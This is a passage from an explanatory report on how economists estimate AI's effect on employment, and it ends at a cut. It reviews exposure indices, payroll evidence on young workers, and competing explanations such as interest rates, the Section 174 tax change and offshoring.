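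Part of the rise in earnings could result from missing hires. Suppose an occupation has 75 experienced workers paid $1,700 a week and 25 beginners paid $900, an average of $1,500. If five beginners leave and employers don't replace them, the average rises to about $1,532, although nobody has had a raise.

A change in the survey may have added to the sharp increase in measured earnings in exposed occupations in 2024 and 2025. Until April 2024, the survey recorded anyone earning more than $2,884 a week as earning exactly that. Since then, it has recorded the highest earners at the average for the top 3%. That would raise measured pay most in well-paid occupations, which tend to be the exposed ones. Chen and colleagues mention the change but describe no correction for it.

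## What do comparisons of more and less AI-exposed jobs show?

Synthetic control needs occupations unaffected by AI, and few exist. Most researchers instead rank occupations by an AI exposure index, then compare how employment changed in the more and less exposed ones after ChatGPT came out. *Research on AI and the labor market*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, reports that much of the research on AI and labor demand takes this form. This is difference-in-differences, which Chen and colleagues tried before they turned to the combined method.

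### What the regression estimates

Researchers usually fit an equation like this one:

log(employmentⱼₜ) = αⱼ + δₜ + β × xⱼ × Postₜ + εⱼₜ

Here j is an occupation and t is a month. The occupation effect αⱼ is a separate constant for each occupation that accounts for lasting differences in size, such as there being more cashiers than actuaries. The month effect δₜ captures anything that changes employment by the same percentage in all occupations that month. The exposure score is xⱼ, Postₜ is 0 before November 2022 and 1 from then on, and εⱼₜ is noise. The coefficient β is the extra change in employment after ChatGPT's release for each additional unit of exposure.

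With only two groups, scored 1 and 0, β is the change in the exposed group minus the change in the other. Suppose exposed jobs fall from 1,000 to 950 while less exposed jobs grow from 1,000 to 1,040. The changes are −5% and +4%, so β is about −9%. At least three different histories could have produced it:

| What AI did | Jobs in each group without AI | Effect on exposed jobs | Effect on less exposed jobs | Total |
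|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed exposed jobs | 1,040 | −90 | 0 | −90 |
| Moved workers between groups | 995 | −45 | +45 | 0 |
| Created less exposed jobs | 950 | 0 | +90 | +90 |

The regression can't separate these, because the month effect absorbs anything that happens to both groups. β is therefore a relative effect, the gap between the two groups. Estimating the total effect from β, meaning the change in employment across the whole economy, requires an assumption about how AI affected the less exposed jobs.

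### Testing for parallel trends

Every row of the table relies on the assumption of parallel trends, which means that employment in the two groups would have changed in parallel without AI. Researchers usually check this with an event study, which estimates a separate β for each month. If the estimates before November 2022 are all close to zero, the study passes the pre-trend test.

In *Pretest with Caution* (2022), the economist Jonathan Roth argues that passing a test for pre-existing trends proves little. Suppose employment in exposed occupations had been falling by 0.2 points a month relative to other occupations for a year before ChatGPT, or 2.4 points in total. If the margin of error is 3 points, the test will probably miss the decline. At the same rate, the decline over the 43 months from November 2022 to June 2026 would be 8.6 points, which would look like an effect of AI.

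Roth also shows that passing the test can make the error worse. Event studies compare every month with the last one before the event. If that month's figure happens to be too high, it hides the earlier decline and exaggerates the later one. Studies that pass by luck therefore tend to overstate the effect more than a study chosen at random.

Ashesh Rambachan and Roth proposed an alternative in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (2023), in which the analyst states how badly parallel trends might fail and reports the range of effects consistent with that. In one version, the analyst assumes that the groups drift apart after the event by no more than some multiple of the largest drift before it. In another, the analyst extends the earlier trend and lets its slope change by a limited amount each month. Readers can then see how large the failure must be before the range includes zero.

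The payroll data on young workers show no clear effect of AI under the second version. Exposed occupations lost about 0.45 points a month between mid-2020 and ChatGPT's release. At that rate they would have lost another 19 points by June 2026, slightly more than the 17 they did lose, which leaves no loss to attribute to AI. If the slope could change by just 0.02 points each month, the possible effects range from a loss of about 17 points to a gain of about 21. Attributing the loss to AI therefore requires an argument about why the earlier decline should have stopped, such as that it was the end of a pandemic boom.

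Exposure is also a matter of degree, and occupations may respond differently to the same degree of exposure. Brantly Callaway, Andrew Goodman-Bacon and Pedro Sant'Anna examine this problem in *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (2024). Suppose accountants have an exposure score of 0.6 and nurses 0.3, and that AI cuts accountants' employment by 10% and raises nurses' by 5%. The measured difference is 15 points. But if accountants had been only as exposed as nurses, AI might have cut their employment by 2%. In that case, the extra exposure reduced accountants' employment by 8 points, and the other 7 points come from the two occupations' different responses to the same exposure.

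To attribute differences between more and less exposed occupations to AI exposure, an analyst needs more than the ordinary parallel trends assumption, which concerns only what would have happened without AI. The analyst must also assume that less exposed occupations would have responded to high exposure just as the highly exposed ones did. It is hard to believe, for example, that nurses would have responded the way accountants did.

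### How the indices score a job

Many studies use an index from *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock. They took the tasks that O*NET lists for each occupation and had people, and separately the AI model GPT-4, judge whether a language model could halve the time each task takes. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in *AI and Jobs*, a study for the Economic Innovation Group, describe how the preferred score combines the answers:

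exposure = (tasks a model alone could speed up + 0.5 × tasks that also need other software) / all tasks

Suppose an office job has ten tasks. A model alone could speed up two of them, and it could speed up six more with extra software. Counting those six at half weight gives a score of (2 + 3) / 10, or 0.5. Leaving them out would give 0.2, and counting them fully would give 0.8.

*Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) describes a new index for which seven AI models rated all 18,796 pairs of occupation and task. It differs most from the earlier index in how much credit it gives for software that nobody has built yet, a choice no data can settle. The new index counts fewer exposed workers than the old one if it gives half credit for such software, but more if it gives none.

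Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans built their index before ChatGPT and based it on human abilities instead of tasks. They surveyed about 2,000 online gig workers on how closely AI applications related to each ability in O*NET, then weighted the abilities by how much each occupation uses them. Genetic counselors and financial examiners score near the top, and dancers near the bottom. Eckhardt and Goldschlag note that the score doesn't distinguish AI that replaces workers from AI that makes them more productive.

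The Anthropic Economic Index is based on how people use Claude instead of on judgments about which tasks are exposed to AI. Anthropic matches conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks and publishes the share that involves each task. It has also combined these shares with the scores from *GPTs are GPTs* to give more weight to tasks people use Claude for.

Measures of AI exposure differ a good deal. Crane and Soto found that Anthropic's index and the one from *GPTs are GPTs* overlap on only about half of the most exposed fifth of workers. Two lists drawn at random would overlap on a fifth, but a study that switched from one index to the other would still replace about half of the workers it treats as most affected. An index that Michael Webb built from the text of patents differs even more. It ranks engineering and low-skilled manual occupations highest, according to *AI and jobs. A review of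 theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025).

The same method gives different exposure scores when a different AI model does the rating. For *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, researchers at Northwestern University asked four AI models to score occupations. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Google's Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower.

To test how much the choice of AI usage data affects employment estimates, Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, ran the same difference-in-differences regression ten times on census survey data for 2015 to 2024, changing only the source of the usage figures. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered employment by 0.12 percentage points with the earliest data on consumer use of Claude, and by 0.22 points with the latest. With data from Anthropic's business customers, the estimated effect was positive.

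An AI platform's users are not representative of workers. People in computer and mathematical occupations hold 3.4% of American jobs but account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of business ones. When Yin and Ogut adjusted each occupation's exposure score for how overrepresented it was, the estimate from Claude data shrank by 93% and became statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate from Microsoft's Copilot data shrank by 42% and remained statistically significant.

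That correction probably goes too far. Programmers use Claude heavily partly because it can do a lot of their work, so adjusting for their heavy use removes some real exposure. Yin and Ogut treat the adjusted and unadjusted figures as the ends of a range, assuming that the remaining bias runs in the same direction.

### Young workers in the payroll records

The most widely discussed comparison of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues released in August 2025 and revised a year later. It uses ADP payroll records for full-time employees under 70 and sorts their occupations into fifths by AI exposure, using the GPT-4 scores from *GPTs are GPTs*.

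About 30% of the records have no job title. Where possible, the researchers filled in the occupation from the same worker's records in other months. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations was 12% lower in June 2026 than in November 2022 with these occupations filled in, and 8% lower without them.

Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths together fell by about 11%, while their employment in the other three fifths grew by about 10%. For every 100 exposed jobs in November 2022 there were 89 in June 2026, when there would have been 110 if they had kept pace. The shortfall is 21 jobs out of 110, which gives the headline figure:

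1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 19%

The baseline is the growth of less exposed jobs among people of the same age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer this comparison because it uses no statistical model, though the result still depends on how they divide jobs into fifths by AI exposure.

Treating 19% as AI's effect on exposed jobs also assumes that the less exposed jobs grew by 10% for reasons unrelated to AI. The exposed fifths held about 57% of this age group's jobs in November 2022, and the group's total employment fell by only 1.9%. If AI had only moved young people from exposed jobs into the others, both sets of jobs would have shrunk by 1.9% without it. AI would then have reduced exposed jobs by about 9% and left young people's total employment unchanged. Some young people very likely did move this way, so 19% probably overstates AI's effect on exposed jobs even if AI caused the whole divergence.

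Older workers serve as a check. If exposed occupations had run into trouble of some other kind, such as weak demand for accounting services, experienced accountants should have suffered too. The researchers compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, at firms in the data since 2018. The table gives the difference in employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026, in percentage points:

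| Age | No controls | Controlling for education |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

Only the first figure, −17.9, is statistically significant at the 5% level. The check is good evidence against anything that made employers cut exposed workers of all ages. It is weaker evidence against causes that reduce hiring, because an employer that stops recruiting for any reason loses few 45-year-olds.

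The result doesn't depend much on the choice of index. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other measures, including Felten's and one based on Copilot conversations, and each time young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 10% to 13%. That is reassuring given how much the indices disagree, but all of them largely separate desk work from manual work, so any other cause that hurt young office workers would also affect the results for every index.

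### Handing over a task or working on it together

Anthropic classifies a Claude conversation as automation if the user hands over a task or only passes back results until they are right. Conversations in which the user refines a draft, learns something or checks work with Claude's help count as what Brynjolfsson and colleagues call complementary use. If AI is taking over entry-level work, young people's employment should fall more in occupations where automation is common.

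They tested this by putting each occupation's automation, complementary use and overall use into one regression. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 10 points for each additional standard deviation of automation. The estimates for the other two measures were small and not statistically significant. The automation estimate shrank steadily with age, to less than 1 point for people over 40. Complementary use was associated with slightly faster employment growth among workers aged 41 to 49.

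The researchers consider this their most direct evidence of how AI might be having an effect, and other explanations don't obviously predict the pattern. But the classification describes how people use one chatbot. A customer service manager asking Claude to write a reply and an employer replacing the whole department with software would each count as automation at most once, though only the second would eliminate jobs.

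### Comparisons within the same firm

Young people in exposed jobs might simply work for firms that have done badly. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues added an effect for every firm in every month, so that the regression compares more and less exposed jobs at the same firm at the same time. Anything that makes a firm cut all its hiring by the same proportion then doesn't affect the comparison.

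In the November 2025 version of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs had fallen 15 log points, or about 14%, relative to the least exposed jobs in the same firm. The August 2026 revision puts the decline at about 7 log points for the most exposed fifth of jobs and 11 for the next fifth. Under the first version's strict sample rules, which keep only firms with many young workers, the estimate for the most exposed fifth was 5 log points and no longer statistically significant.

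Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the within-firm estimates were the most sensitive to changes in how they prepared the data. They had improved the table linking ADP's occupation codes to the exposure scores and filled in missing codes. A result that shrinks by about half after the data are improved is not a solid basis for measuring AI's effect. The estimates remain negative, though, and the one for the second most exposed fifth has hardly changed. If the within-firm estimates are closer to the truth, a good part of the raw gap reflects which firms young people work for.

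### What happens when education is held constant

The second column of the table adds a control for the share of an occupation's workers who have a college degree. This halves the estimate for young workers, from about −0.18 to −0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.20 to +0.01. In the larger sample of firms in the data since 2021, the estimate falls from −0.19 to −0.06 and is not statistically significant.

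On one reading, the smaller figure is more accurate. Something unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates in particular. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, so in a comparison that ignores education, that harm would look like an effect of AI.

The other reading is that the control removes part of the effect researchers are trying to measure. Language models are good at what people learn from textbooks, and a job's degree requirement roughly indicates how much of that knowledge it uses. If AI reduces demand for junior analysts because their work relies on textbook knowledge, comparing them only with other graduate occupations hides much of that drop. Economists call this a bad control, meaning a variable that the cause works through.

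The data can't easily separate the effect of AI exposure from that of education because the two are so closely correlated. In every occupation in the least exposed fifth, at most 35% of workers have a degree. A regression that compares highly exposed and barely exposed occupations with the same share of graduates therefore has few real pairs to compare and relies on extrapolation for the rest.

The employment gap between more and less AI-exposed jobs also appears among occupations where few workers have degrees, which a shock to graduates doesn't explain. But where more than 70% of workers have degrees, employment fell overall and exposure made much less difference. That looks like a problem for graduates in general, though it could also arise if AI affects nearly all graduate jobs about equally. Neither figure is clearly right, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the two as a range.

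In *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call their findings "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates", and they don't claim that AI caused all or any particular part of the gap. They think AI may well have played a meaningful role, mainly because the gap kept widening into 2026 and is concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks.

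### Whether the gap exists outside the payroll data

ADP's clients are larger than the typical American firm, and the firms in the sample added 6.3% to their staff between November 2022 and June 2026, twice the national rate, so findings about them may not apply elsewhere. The American Community Survey matches the ADP data for office industries, but its overall gap for young workers in 2022–24 was −0.022, compared with −0.132 in the ADP data. The survey's margin of error runs from −0.055 to +0.011, which is hard to reconcile with a national gap near ADP's.

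Restricting the survey to full-time employees, like those in the ADP sample, left the gap almost unchanged at −0.019. Some of the difference could come from young people moving to firms outside the ADP sample. In that case, the ADP firms did employ fewer young people, but the jobs weren't missing from the economy.

*You're (not) Hired* (2026), by Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau, uses the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which draw on state unemployment insurance records and cover nearly all private employers. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Tucker finds a similar pattern by age and exposure, with fewer young people entering entry-level work, but also finds that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. Unlike the ADP data, these records aren't limited to employers that use ADP. But they give a worker's industry, not occupation, so a bank's tellers and programmers count as equally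 exposed. The study therefore supports the direction of the ADP result but provides little evidence of its size for particular jobs.

### Studies that find little

Several studies of the whole workforce find no sign that AI has affected jobs. In October 2025, researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale reported in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low AI exposure had stayed remarkably steady in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations was changing a little faster than in the past, but the faster change began before AI was in wide use, as Datamation (2025) reported.

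This is compatible with a large effect on the young. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up about 7.6% of the workforce, by Crane and Soto's estimate. If 57% of them were in exposed jobs, as in the ADP data, young workers in exposed jobs would be about 4% of all workers. An 11% fall in their number would lower the exposed share of the workforce by about half a percentage point, which could easily be missed in the total.

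Eckhardt and Goldschlag studied unemployment, using the government's household survey and Felten's index. Between 2022 and early 2025, the unemployment rate rose by 0.30 percentage points for the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.94 points for the least exposed. Exposed workers also weren't leaving the labor force more often or moving to less exposed occupations. On two of the four other indices they tried, exposed workers did worse than others, by 0.2 to 0.3 points. Eckhardt and Goldschlag add that exposed workers are better educated and better paid, so even a clear difference wouldn't have shown that AI was the cause.

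SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?* (2026) extends their calculation by about a year. The rise since 2022 is now 0.77 points for the most exposed workers and 0.85 for the least exposed. SIEPR takes this as a sign that the labor market is weakening generally and that AI's effect on total employment is probably small. But the rise had been 0.64 points smaller for the most exposed workers, and that gap has shrunk to 0.08. Some of the change may be noise, because the figures come from a sample of households. If the change continues, this calculation, the best-known null result, will become evidence of an effect.

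SIEPR is more open to the idea that AI is partly why young people are struggling. It points out that once Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls to an earlier version of their study, the decline among entry-level workers was not notable until 2024. A later start fits better with AI as the cause, since AI models were still quite limited in 2022.

In the household survey, Anthropic's economists found no measurable rise in unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers compared with workers who had no exposure. However, the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds found jobs in highly exposed occupations had dropped by about half a percentage point since 2022, or 14%, according to IBTimes UK. A change like that would mostly not show up in unemployment figures, which don't count people who settle for other work.

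## Do higher interest rates explain the slowdown?

The young workers' gap opened during the steepest rise in American interest rates in four decades. The Federal Reserve raised its main policy rate, the federal funds rate, from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5% in July 2023, and ChatGPT came out eight months into that rise. Any harm to office hiring from higher rates therefore began around the same time as any harm from AI.

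### Why hiring falls before layoffs rise

Higher interest rates discourage investment, which lowers production, so employers need fewer people. Zens, Böck and Zörner (2020), in *The heterogeneous impact of monetary policy on the US labor market*, describe this as the usual channel. Employers can make much of the adjustment by not replacing people who leave, which avoids severance pay and is easy to reverse.

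Hiring someone is also partly an investment. Suppose it costs a firm $20,000 to recruit and train a junior analyst, who then brings in $5,500 a year more than the firm pays them, for four years. With an interest rate of r, the analyst is worth this much to the firm today:

value = 5,500/(1 + r) + 5,500/(1 + r)² + 5,500/(1 + r)³ + 5,500/(1 + r)⁴

At a 2% interest rate, the income the firm expects from a new analyst is worth about $20,900 today, which is more than the training costs, so the firm hires. At 7% it is worth about $18,600, which is less than the training costs, so the firm leaves the post empty. But the firm has already paid to train its current analysts, and each still brings in $5,500 a year, so it has no reason to lay them off. Beginners usually take longer to repay their training than experienced recruits, so higher rates can hurt them more even if AI has no part in it.

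Both explanations, higher interest rates and technology, predict fewer hires and few layoffs. In *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Atkinson and Yamco find that the drop comes from fewer people entering these jobs from outside the workforce. This finding doesn't help to choose between the two explanations.

### The case for interest rates

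Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) make the fullest argument that higher interest rates explain the slowdown in *Looking for the Ladder*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group. They were responding to the first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, from August 2025. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, so they have a stake in the answer.

They argue that employers could not have replaced junior staff with AI quickly enough to explain the employment figures. Among software engineers and customer service workers, the study's two main examples, almost half of the fall in young people's employment had happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not let companies build ChatGPT's technology into their own software until March of that year, and the business version of ChatGPT came out in August. In a Census Bureau survey from late 2023, fewer than 10% of large firms planned to use AI to produce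 goods or services in the following six months.

That is a good argument about 2023, but it gets weaker with each later year. The survey also asks only about firms' use of AI, and the share of American workers who use it has approached 50%, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. A manager whose staff use chatbots on their own initiative may put off filling a vacancy. Employers might also delay hiring because they expect AI to improve, but an experiment cited by Frank and colleagues provides some evidence against this. Employers who saw what AI could do raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate, but didn't change their hiring plans to match.

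Iscenko and Curto Millet also examined 238 million job postings collected by the data company Lightcast. Postings for the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. The researchers argue that employment fell later because firms stopped replacing people who left, which reduced the workforce gradually.

But the objection about speed also applies to interest rates. The Federal Reserve's first increase, in March 2022, was only a quarter of a percentage point, and job postings began to fall within weeks. Economists usually assume that employment takes at least a few months to respond. Investors had expected the increases, so companies may have started cutting back early. But postings could also have peaked in the spring of 2022 because the pandemic hiring boom was ending, whatever the Federal Reserve did.

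The next part of their argument is about age. Suppose an occupation employs the same number of people at every age from 22 to 65, and its employers neither hire nor lay off anyone for a year. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because its 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds replace them. Every older group stays the same size, because as many people age into it as age out. The workforce shrinks by only about 2%, and all of the loss is in the youngest group.

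If AI were replacing beginners, postings for junior jobs should have fallen more than postings for senior ones. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, the two fell roughly in parallel and junior postings stabilized sooner. According to Frank and colleagues, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found much the same using a different exposure measure, but their data also came from Lightcast.

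The gap also appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, so an equal slowdown in all hiring probably didn't produce it. That doesn't rule out a steeper slowdown in exposed jobs, which Iscenko and Curto Millet think happened.

Iscenko and Curto Millet therefore have to explain why higher rates would hurt exposed jobs most. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. They consider these sectors the most sensitive to the cost of capital. That is plausible for software companies that depend on investors, but this part of their argument has the least direct evidence.

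In support of the interest-rate explanation, Iscenko and Curto Millet cite Zens and colleagues, who found that rate increases raise unemployment most among people whose work is easy to automate or offshore. But that study counts routine, standardized tasks as easy to automate, and it also found large effects among the least skilled workers, whereas jobs exposed to generative AI more often require a degree. Iscenko and Curto Millet also point out that postings for exposed jobs fell further than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been responsible. In the payroll records, though, hiring fell less in exposed jobs than in others during the pandemic. If postings were a poor guide to hiring in 2020, they may have been in 2022 as well.

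### Interest rates and unemployment claims

The unemployment claims that Frank and colleagues studied provide some of the best evidence for the interest-rate explanation. Unemployment risk is usually lower in exposed occupations, and the researchers estimated how that advantage changed with the federal funds rate between 2015 and October 2025. Writing r for the rate in percent, their estimate is:

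risk in a fully exposed occupation / risk in an unexposed one = 10^(−0.467 + 0.075 × r)

The exposed occupation's risk is 66% lower at an interest rate of zero, but only 19% lower at 5%. When the researchers left out this link between exposure and rates, exposed occupations seemed to do much worse after ChatGPT's release. When they included it, the apparent effect of ChatGPT was no longer statistically significant.

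Frank and colleagues do not claim that interest rates caused the change. The federal funds rate was above 3% in only two months of their data before ChatGPT's release, so they have very little information about high rates without chatbots. Rates were also near zero in 2020 and 2021, when remote work was protecting office workers from unemployment, so the regression could be attributing some of the effect of remote work to low interest rates. It shows that a study dated from November 2022 can mistake the effect of rates for the effect of AI, but it is also possible to mistake the effect of AI for the effect of rates.

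### Controlling for rate sensitivity

If higher interest rates caused the gap, it should shrink when researchers compare occupations that are equally sensitive to rates. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tested this in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a reply published in February, using occupational estimates that Zens and colleagues had shared with them. They found that AI exposure and rate sensitivity were negatively correlated. Construction jobs, for example, are highly sensitive to rates but barely exposed to AI. Young workers in the most AI-exposed jobs also did worse than average whether their occupations were above or below the median in rate sensitivity.

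The August revision of the main study added interest-rate sensitivity to the regression. Among firms in the payroll data since 2018, the gap for young workers barely changed, from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. In the larger sample of firms in the data since 2021, the estimate fell from 19.3 to 17.4 points.

A control can remove the effect of interest rates only if it measures how strongly rates affected each occupation's hiring after 2022. There is good reason to doubt that this one does, because Zens and colleagues estimated how unemployment responded to rate changes before 2020, in 32 broad groups of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates mostly reflect effects on goods-producing industries. The estimates may therefore be a poor guide to how software or consulting firms responded to the 2022 rate increases, which followed two years of very low rates.

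The estimates also combine workers of all ages, and they measure unemployment, which leaves out most graduates who were never hired. An occupation could therefore look insensitive to interest rates even if higher rates had kept beginners out of it.

The method also treats rate increases and cuts as having equal and opposite effects. *Heterogeneous labor market response to monetary policy* (Singh, Suda and Zervou, 2022) finds that the effects on firms' hiring are not symmetric, and that increases slow hiring more at large firms than at small ones. Since ADP's clients tend to be large, higher rates could partly explain why the payroll records show a bigger gap than national surveys do.

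Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used another measure. They estimated how employment in 300 industries responded, over two years, to surprise changes in monetary policy between 2000 and 2019, and checked whether the industries with the largest responses also suffered most from the recent rate increases. Employment in the most sensitive fifth of industries grew about 3 percentage points less than elsewhere in 2023 and 2024, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

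When Meng and Chen ranked occupations by this measure instead of by AI exposure, young workers in the most sensitive ones had gained about 10 points relative to other young workers, after subtracting the same difference among older workers. If higher interest rates explained the slowdown, the young workers in those occupations should have lost ground. But the measure is poor at identifying which industries the recent rate increases hurt, so Meng and Chen conclude that it can't rule out interest rates as an explanation.

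### After rates stopped rising

The later years are more informative because interest rates and AI capabilities stopped rising together. The Federal Reserve last raised rates in July 2023 and began cutting them in September 2024, while AI models kept improving. If higher rates were the main cause, the gap should eventually have stopped growing and begun to close.

The young workers' shortfall was still growing in June 2026, almost three years after the last interest rate increase. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘It’s not going away’* that young people's employment in highly exposed occupations fell by 2.8% in the year to April 2024 and by 3.8% in the year to April 2026. Employment of the same age group in the least exposed occupations was growing by 2% a year.

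However, the gap can keep widening after hiring has stopped falling. Suppose an occupation recruits only 22-year-olds, nobody quits, and employers cut recruitment by 20% and keep it there. The group aged 22 to 25 is 5% smaller after one year, 10% after two and 20% after four, when it stops shrinking. A single lasting drop in hiring in 2022 could therefore produce a gap that widened until 2026. But young workers change jobs often, which should shorten the process, and lower rates should have raised hiring from late 2024. The continued widening is still good evidence against interest rates as the main cause, though less decisive than it first appears.

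In their February reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that something other than AI probably caused at least part of the decline before 2024, because the decline isn't significant in their within-firm comparisons until that year. Higher interest rates and the end of overhiring are obvious candidates.

Earlier downturns show that a gap of this kind can appear without AI. Meng and Chen used government records to compare young workers with older ones, both in industries that are now highly exposed to AI and in other industries. Young workers in the exposed industries lost 17 log points after the 2001 recession, 19 after the 2008–09 recession and 18 in the recent period. These industries seem to hire fewer beginners whenever business is poor.

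But there has been no recession since 2022. In the recession-free periods Meng and Chen examined between 2004 and 2019, the same measure mostly stayed between −8 and +8 log points. Older workers' employment in the exposed industries also fell in both earlier episodes. This time it rose by about 2%, although the margin of error includes zero. Anyone who blames interest rates has to explain why an increase that caused no recession did as much relative harm to beginners as two recessions.

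Tucker (2026) provides the most useful estimate of the size of the effect in the Census Bureau study, *You're (not) Hired*. Tucker calculated that monetary policy shocks through 2023 may explain up to a quarter of young workers' relative decline in employment by the middle of 2025, but found no evidence that they explain the rapid drop in hiring. *You're (not) Hired* puts the decline in the most exposed industries at 12% over ten quarters, so higher rates would account for at most about 3 percentage points. The estimate is based on past responses to monetary policy, so it would be too low if the 2022 rate increases had unusually large effects on office work.

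Higher rates may also have slowed hiring in every occupation, which would add to the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs without changing the gap between exposed and less exposed workers.

### The tax on software development

Another change in 2022 made programmers in particular more expensive. From that tax year, Section 174 of the US tax code required companies to spread the deduction for domestic research costs, including software developers' pay, over five years instead of taking it in the year they spent the money.

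Suppose a company earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers. Under the old rule it had no taxable profit. The new rule spread the deduction over five years, starting halfway through the first, so the company could deduct only a tenth of the spending in that year. It therefore owed 21% of the remaining $900,000, or $189,000. If it kept spending the same amount, older deductions would build up and the bill would fall to $147,000 in the second year and to nothing by the sixth. This was in effect an interest-free loan to the government, which costs the company more when interest rates are high.

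The evidence on hiring is mixed. Frank and colleagues point out that the rule took effect just as unemployment risk in exposed jobs began to rise, and that postings for software developers peaked in early 2022. But they present the link as a hypothesis and know of no peer-reviewed estimate of the rule's effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the rule is unlikely to explain their results, because the gap for young workers persists when they exclude computer occupations or technology firms.

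They are probably right about young workers in general, since a tax on software development gives employers no direct reason to hire fewer customer service staff. The tax is a better candidate for explaining the missing coders, because it applied to any company that developed software and so could have reduced programming jobs at banks as well as at technology firms. But the timing is a problem here too. For a company with steady spending, the extra tax was highest in the first year, while the gap between coders and their industry-based baseline did not widen noticeably until mid-2024.

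### Evidence that would separate rates from AI

The two explanations lead to different predictions, some of which researchers can already check:

| Evidence | If higher rates are the main cause | If AI is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Young workers' gap after rate cuts | Narrows after a delay | Persists or widens as AI improves |
| Equally exposed firms with little need to borrow | Small gap | Large gap if they use AI |
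| Countries where rates rose little | Small gap | Large gap if employers use AI |
| Jobs in which people hand whole tasks to AI | No worse than other exposed jobs | Worse than other exposed jobs |

The payroll data favor AI as the explanation on the first and last rows of the table, although people's use of Claude is only a rough guide to what employers do. Comparing countries would help because central banks did not all act together. Japan kept its policy rate at or below about zero until 2024. A similar gap there would be hard to blame on Japanese interest rates, but a researcher would have to allow for Japan's shrinking number of young people.

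Workers' ages provide another test. If employers stopped hiring beginners only while rates were high, new graduates should now be finding work again, and the gap should move from 22-to-25-year-olds to people in their late twenties as those who missed out in 2023 get older. If AI is doing the work that beginners used to do, the gap should persist among new graduates and also spread to older groups as earlier graduates age.

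## Can offshoring and remote work be told apart from AI?

Offshoring is hard to tell apart from AI because it affects many of the same jobs. If a manager can describe a task in writing, send it over the internet and check the result on a screen, it could go to an AI model or to an engineer in Bangalore. Remote work creates a similar problem for researchers, because the jobs people can do from home are mostly the ones that rank high on AI exposure indices. Interest rates are easier to separate from AI because they affect somewhat different occupations. Construction, for example, is sensitive to rates but barely exposed to AI.

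### Which jobs could move abroad?

Blinder (2007), in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, scored 817 occupations by how easily employers could move the work to another country, with 100 as the highest score. The scores depended mainly on whether workers have to be at a particular place in the US or meet customers in person. Computer programmers and data entry keyers scored 100, telephone operators 95 and billing clerks 90, while lawyers, judges and farmers scored 25 or less. From these scores, Blinder estimated that 22% to 29% of American jobs were potentially offshorable or would become so within a decade or two. He did not estimate how many would actually leave.

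Blinder rated whether a person elsewhere could do the work, not whether software could. His scores overlap with AI exposure indices most in computing. PRB, a population research organization, lists Blinder's ten most offshorable occupations, and six are computer or mathematical ones, the group that uses Claude most. The measures differ for office work tied to a particular place. Bank tellers and receptionists have relatively high AI exposure, but most of them deal with customers in person, so offshoring can't easily explain a fall in their numbers.

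Blinder's scores are personal judgments that only rank occupations, so a score of 90 doesn't mean a 90% chance of moving abroad. An earlier index by the economist Lori Kletzer used a mechanical rule based on how geographically concentrated each occupation was within the US. It rated lawyers and judges 96% tradable and data entry keyers 7%, nearly the reverse of Blinder's ranking.

Blinder's index was a poor forecast of job losses. Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, matched it to census data for 414 occupations and found no relationship between an occupation's score and its job growth over the following decade. The share of people working from home had risen most in the highest-scoring occupations, so employers seem to have used better communications to hire remote workers within the country. *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, a survey-based study, also found no systematic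 effect of offshorability on layoffs.

That is less reassuring about missing growth than about layoffs. Programming jobs could have grown at an average rate even while offshoring held them back, if demand for software would otherwise have made them grow much faster. Ozimek's data also stop in 2017, before many more companies learned to manage remote workers during the pandemic.

### Missing at home, present abroad

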